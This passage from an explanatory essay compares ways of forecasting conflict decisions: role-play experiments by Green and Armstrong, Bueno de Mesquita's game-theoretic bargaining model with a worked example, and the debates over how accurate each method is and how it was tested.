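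This resembles predicting a program by running a copy of it, although a student who has read a page about the role is only a rough copy. Role-playing may still reproduce reactions that are hard to work out from outside. For instance, the nurses were angry that management had already given much larger rises to intensive care nurses and junior doctors. A student who has to sit opposite the managers and accept less may feel some of that anger, and may see its importance better than someone who only reads about it.

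If this explanation is right, thinking about each side's point of view shouldn't be enough. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, tested this with nine conflicts. They gave participants descriptions of all the roles and asked them to work out what each party would want and how likely it was to get it. Students were right 33 percent of the time and naval postgraduates, treated as experts in the study, were right 31 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for chance. In earlier experiments with the same conflicts, groups who acted out the roles had been right 60 percent of the time. Green and Armstrong concluded that the interactions between the parties are too complicated to work out without experiencing them.

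As a 2014 blog post about *Role Thinking* points out, the people who thought about the roles worked alone while the role-players worked in groups, so discussion itself might explain part of the difference. Green and Armstrong assumed that groups thinking about roles would do little better than individuals, but they didn't test this. The drug company case fits their explanation, since role-play had no advantage over the game theorists when nobody played the other side, but it is only one case.

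A forecaster working alone may do better by looking for similar conflicts in the past. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports that forecasters who used such analogies in a structured way were right 45 percent of the time.

### Were the outcomes already known?

The researchers usually knew how the conflicts had ended, though the participants didn't. Green says the lists of possible decisions were written after the conflicts ended, except in the football and nursing disputes. Someone who knows the ending may write a description that emphasises whatever led to it, or leave out options that seemed realistic at the time. This could make the task easier for every method, so it doesn't obviously explain why role-play did better than the others. But because of it, a company facing a new dispute shouldn't count on 62 percent. Green called for more tests on unresolved conflicts.

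He gives one example of a forecast made in advance. In 1999, New Zealand was about to split up its state electricity generator, and a private competitor, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of the new companies. The role-players behaved so differently from what the executives thought sensible that Contact ignored the result. One of its managers later said the exercise had predicted what happened. This is an anecdote from someone who knew the outcome, and companies have less reason to talk about role-plays that were wrong.

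Language models could act out a conflict hundreds of times at little cost, but tests on past conflicts would be even less reliable with them than with students. A model's training data may include accounts of a dispute, and the model may recognise it despite the changed names. The only way to rule this out is to test the model on conflicts that are still unresolved when it makes its forecast.

### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

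The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has forecast political decisions since the 1980s with a computer model based on game theory. Experts on the country or issue supply the information, and the model calculates how the parties will bargain. In the version that Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, describes, the experts estimate four things about each party:

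- its *position* on a scale of possible decisions, for example from 0 to 100;
- its *influence*, or how much it could persuade others if everyone tried as hard as they could;
- the *salience* of the issue, or how high a priority it is for the party;
- its *flexibility*, from 0 for a party that refuses any compromise to 100 for one that would accept any deal.

A simple forecast needs only the first three. It is the average of the positions, with each party's position weighted by its influence times its salience. Suppose three countries are negotiating over how far to cut a fishing quota:

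| Country | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 30 | 3,000 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 90 | 4,500 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 50 | 2,000 |

The weighted average is (20 × 3,000 + 80 × 4,500 + 60 × 2,000) / 9,500, or about 57. Weighted by influence alone, it would be 44. Country A has the most influence, but it cares too little about fish to get its way.

The full model adds rounds of bargaining. In each round, every pair of parties plays a small game twice, taking turns to move first, so ten parties play 90 games. The first mover can make a proposal or keep quiet. The other can accept, make a counterproposal or try to force the first to give in, and a party under pressure can resist or back down. Neither knows whether the other prefers coercion to compromise, or whether it would fight back. Each starts with even odds on both questions and updates them by Bayes' rule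 as the rounds go on.

A party finds a proposal credible if it would give in to pressure, or if the proposal is close enough to its own position given its flexibility. For example, a party at 40 with a flexibility of 20 finds any proposal between 20 and 60 credible. After each round, every party moves to a weighted average of the credible proposals it received, and its influence, salience and flexibility can also change. The forecast is a weighted average of all credible proposals, smoothed over neighbouring rounds. Bargaining stops when the parties' combined payoffs would be lower in the next round.

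The parties look only one round ahead because, Bueno de Mesquita argues, real negotiators don't know how many rounds there will be and so have no last round from which to start backward induction.

### What does 90 percent accuracy mean?

The Carnegie Council introduced a talk by Bueno de Mesquita by mentioning his claim to be 90 percent accurate and crediting him with forecasting, among other things, who would succeed the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. The 90 percent figure covers more than 1,700 cases and comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst who evaluated an older version of his model. Bueno de Mesquita admits that the figure's meaning is less clear than he would like, because most of the published assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy.

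Green objected that the government experts who supplied the model's data were also right about 90 percent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that this left out half of Feder's findings, which distinguished roughly right forecasts from exactly right ones. Both the model and the experts were roughly right about 90 percent of the time, but the model was exactly right in about 60 percent of cases and the experts in half as many. When the two disagreed, the model was right. The 60 percent figure is better evidence for the model than the better-known 90 percent, because the experts reached 90 percent without the model.

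The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied the accuracy of political experts, argued that a high hit rate means little unless we know how hard the questions were (quoted in Bueno de Mesquita, 2010, *Judging Judgment*). A forecaster in a desert city can be right 90 percent of the time by never predicting rain. Someone who always predicts war will never miss one but will raise many false alarms. Tetlock also doubted that beating individual experts is difficult, since the average of their opinions often beats them.

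In reply, Bueno de Mesquita listed questions he had used the model to answer, such as who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the 1991 Soviet coup would succeed. These questions weren't trivial, but a sample of them doesn't show how accurate a simple rule would have been across all 1,700. He also pointed to hundreds of forecasts that journals had accepted or published before the outcomes were known. In a 2009 book, he correctly predicted that the Copenhagen climate summit would fail.

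Outsiders have also found the model hard to check because they had to reconstruct its older version. Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011), in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, found no clear account of that version in the open literature and pieced one together from Bueno de Mesquita's publications.

The political scientist Christopher Achen found that, on 162 issues decided by the European Union, the simple weighted average did about as well as, or better than, every more complicated model that a group of researchers had tested. Bueno de Mesquita then tried his new model on nine other issues for which he had estimates of flexibility. The errors below are in points on a scale from 0 to 100, with all countries given equal influence.

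| Forecast | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| Weighted average of starting positions | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| Older model | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| New model with everyone's flexibility set to 50 | 16.0 | 22.2 |

When he gave all parties equal influence, the new model beat the average on these nine issues only if it used experts' estimates of each party's flexibility. Without them, its mean error was nearly twice that of the average. When he based influence on voting power for issues that didn't need unanimity, the new model without those estimates had a lower median error than the average (10.1 against 12.5) but a much higher mean error (21.9 against 11.8). He reports that the model, also without those estimates, beat the average on the 37 of the 162 issues where the EU had no existing policy to fall back on. Nine issues are very few, and the EU had already made all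 these decisions when he ran the tests. He argues that the EU is a hard case for his model because its members cooperate and trade votes, while the model is about threats and pressure.

### Forecasts further ahead

In a forecasting tournament, many people estimate probabilities for the same questions, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that in Tetlock's early research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away. In a later tournament sponsored by US intelligence, the best forecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than ordinary participants were about events 100 days away. So skill can extend how far ahead forecasts are useful, although accuracy still declines the further ahead people forecast.

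A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat over short periods. If a country has a 3 percent chance of changing its form of government each year, "no change" is right 97 percent of the time after one year, 74 percent after ten years and only 43 percent after 28. A model that predicts change therefore has more room to improve on that forecast over longer periods.

Bueno de Mesquita used data from 1980 to forecast how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008. His model had larger errors during the 1980s than a forecast of no change, but it did better from about 1990. He says it did worse at first because it predicted the changes too early.

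Someone in 1980 might not have been able to make the same forecasts. The model used only data from 1980, but he designed it, and the theory behind its flexibility estimates, after the Cold War had ended and many countries had become democracies.

### Naming the decision and naming the steps

Forecasts of a decision are right less often when they are more detailed. In the football dispute, 88 percent of the game theorists correctly predicted a strike, but only 29 percent also predicted that it would be long.

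The steps leading to a decision are even harder to check. A role-play produces a series of offers, threats and concessions, but Green scored only the final decision. In the nurses' dispute, 18 of the 22 groups matched the real agreement, but they could have reached it in many different ways. Two of the groups were made up of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Neither had reached an agreement after an hour and a half, but when Green asked what they would have decided if they had continued, both chose the real decision.

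Bueno de Mesquita's model also predicts every party's position in each round. But a round has no fixed length, so an analyst has to ask experts how much time it represents. His tests on the European Union compared only the predicted decision with the real one. A model can get that decision right even if the countries never made any of the offers it predicted.
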